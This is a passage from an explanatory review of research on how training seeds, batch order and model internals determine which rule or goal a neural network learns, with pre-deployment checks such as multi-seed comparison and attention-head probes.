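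Other results from the same models are evidence against early commitment. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had reached 99% accuracy on familiar strings, and their behaviour on badly nested strings kept changing in the meantime. This is probably because two rules with the same accuracy can have different losses. A model that classifies 99% of strings correctly still gets some wrong and is unsure about others, so its batches still produce gradients, which may favour one rule. Weight decay can also move a model between solutions that fit the data equally well. Early commitment is most convincing as an explanation when the solutions are equal in every respect that affects an update, which may be rare in practice.

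A direct test would reorder only the early batches or only the late ones, which none of these experiments did. Researchers could adapt Frankle and colleagues' method of copying a partly trained network, then training the copies on different batch orders. If the copies behaved alike on unfamiliar inputs only when they were made late in training, the early batches must have determined which goal the network learned.

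Model size is another reason for caution. The bracket transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and their task was designed to have two perfect solutions. The nearest evidence for ordinary language models comes from the PolyPythias models with 160 and 410 million parameters. Yang and Park taught these models invented facts about which city people live in and which country each city is in. They then asked which country a person lives in, using people whose city the models had learned but whose country the training text never stated. Across seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. The seed therefore still matters at these sizes, but it again changes both the batch order and the initial parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It also measures an ability rather than a goal.

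### What developers can check before deployment

The most direct check is to repeat the training with several seeds and compare the models on inputs unlike the training data. If the models disagree, the data did not determine the behaviour. But a few runs can easily miss such disagreement. If one run in five goes wrong, as in Tartaglini and colleagues' vision transformers, three runs will all look fine about half the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time. If a preference appears in only one run in 512, a developer would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

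Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the goal is the intended one either. CoinRun agents with different seeds made the same mistake, because the training data and the network design favoured the same proxy. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating the pre-training, but all the fine-tuned models may inherit a problem from the model they started from. In Yang and Park's experiments, most poor pre-trained models stayed poor under every fine-tuning order.

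Developers also need to test the model they plan to release, since other seeds only show what the training procedure can produce. In tests with a red line and a yellow gem, almost all of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents seemed to have the same preference or none. Changing the line to green revealed that they had learned different things. A test can separate two goals only if they call for different actions in it, so a developer needs some idea of the possible proxies.

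Signs inside the model may help when such tests are hard to design. Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it draws on. In some models, a head distinguished positions in a string where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. The researchers could detect such a head using only familiar strings. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96% rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head, so a missing head is weaker evidence than a present one. In language models trained to turn statements into questions, 76% of those flagged by a similar sign followed the predicted rule.

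An internal pattern can predict which rule a model follows without helping the model follow it. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns, models with the most common type of these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings. The heads had been interfering with the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted it. Removing a pattern because it predicts unwanted behaviour could therefore make that behaviour worse.

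Yang and Park's results also support looking inside the model. When they trained a poor model to imitate the internal map of a good one, its accuracy after fine-tuning rose from below 0.10 to about 0.28. Training it to imitate the good model's outputs brought no improvement, even though the two models then gave the same most likely next token 83–84% of the time. But simple measurements of the map's geometry hardly predicted which models would generalise.

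Yang and Park found a better predictor by making fine-tuning harder. They added a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations, so that it had to learn the new task largely with the map it already had. Most models did well on familiar questions without the penalty, whether or not they generalised, but the penalty made models with poor maps struggle even on those questions. Accuracy on familiar questions then separated the models that generalised from the others with an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This check detects whether a model has a suitable representation for a task and needs no out-of-distribution data, but it hasn't been tried on models that are equally capable and pursue different goals.
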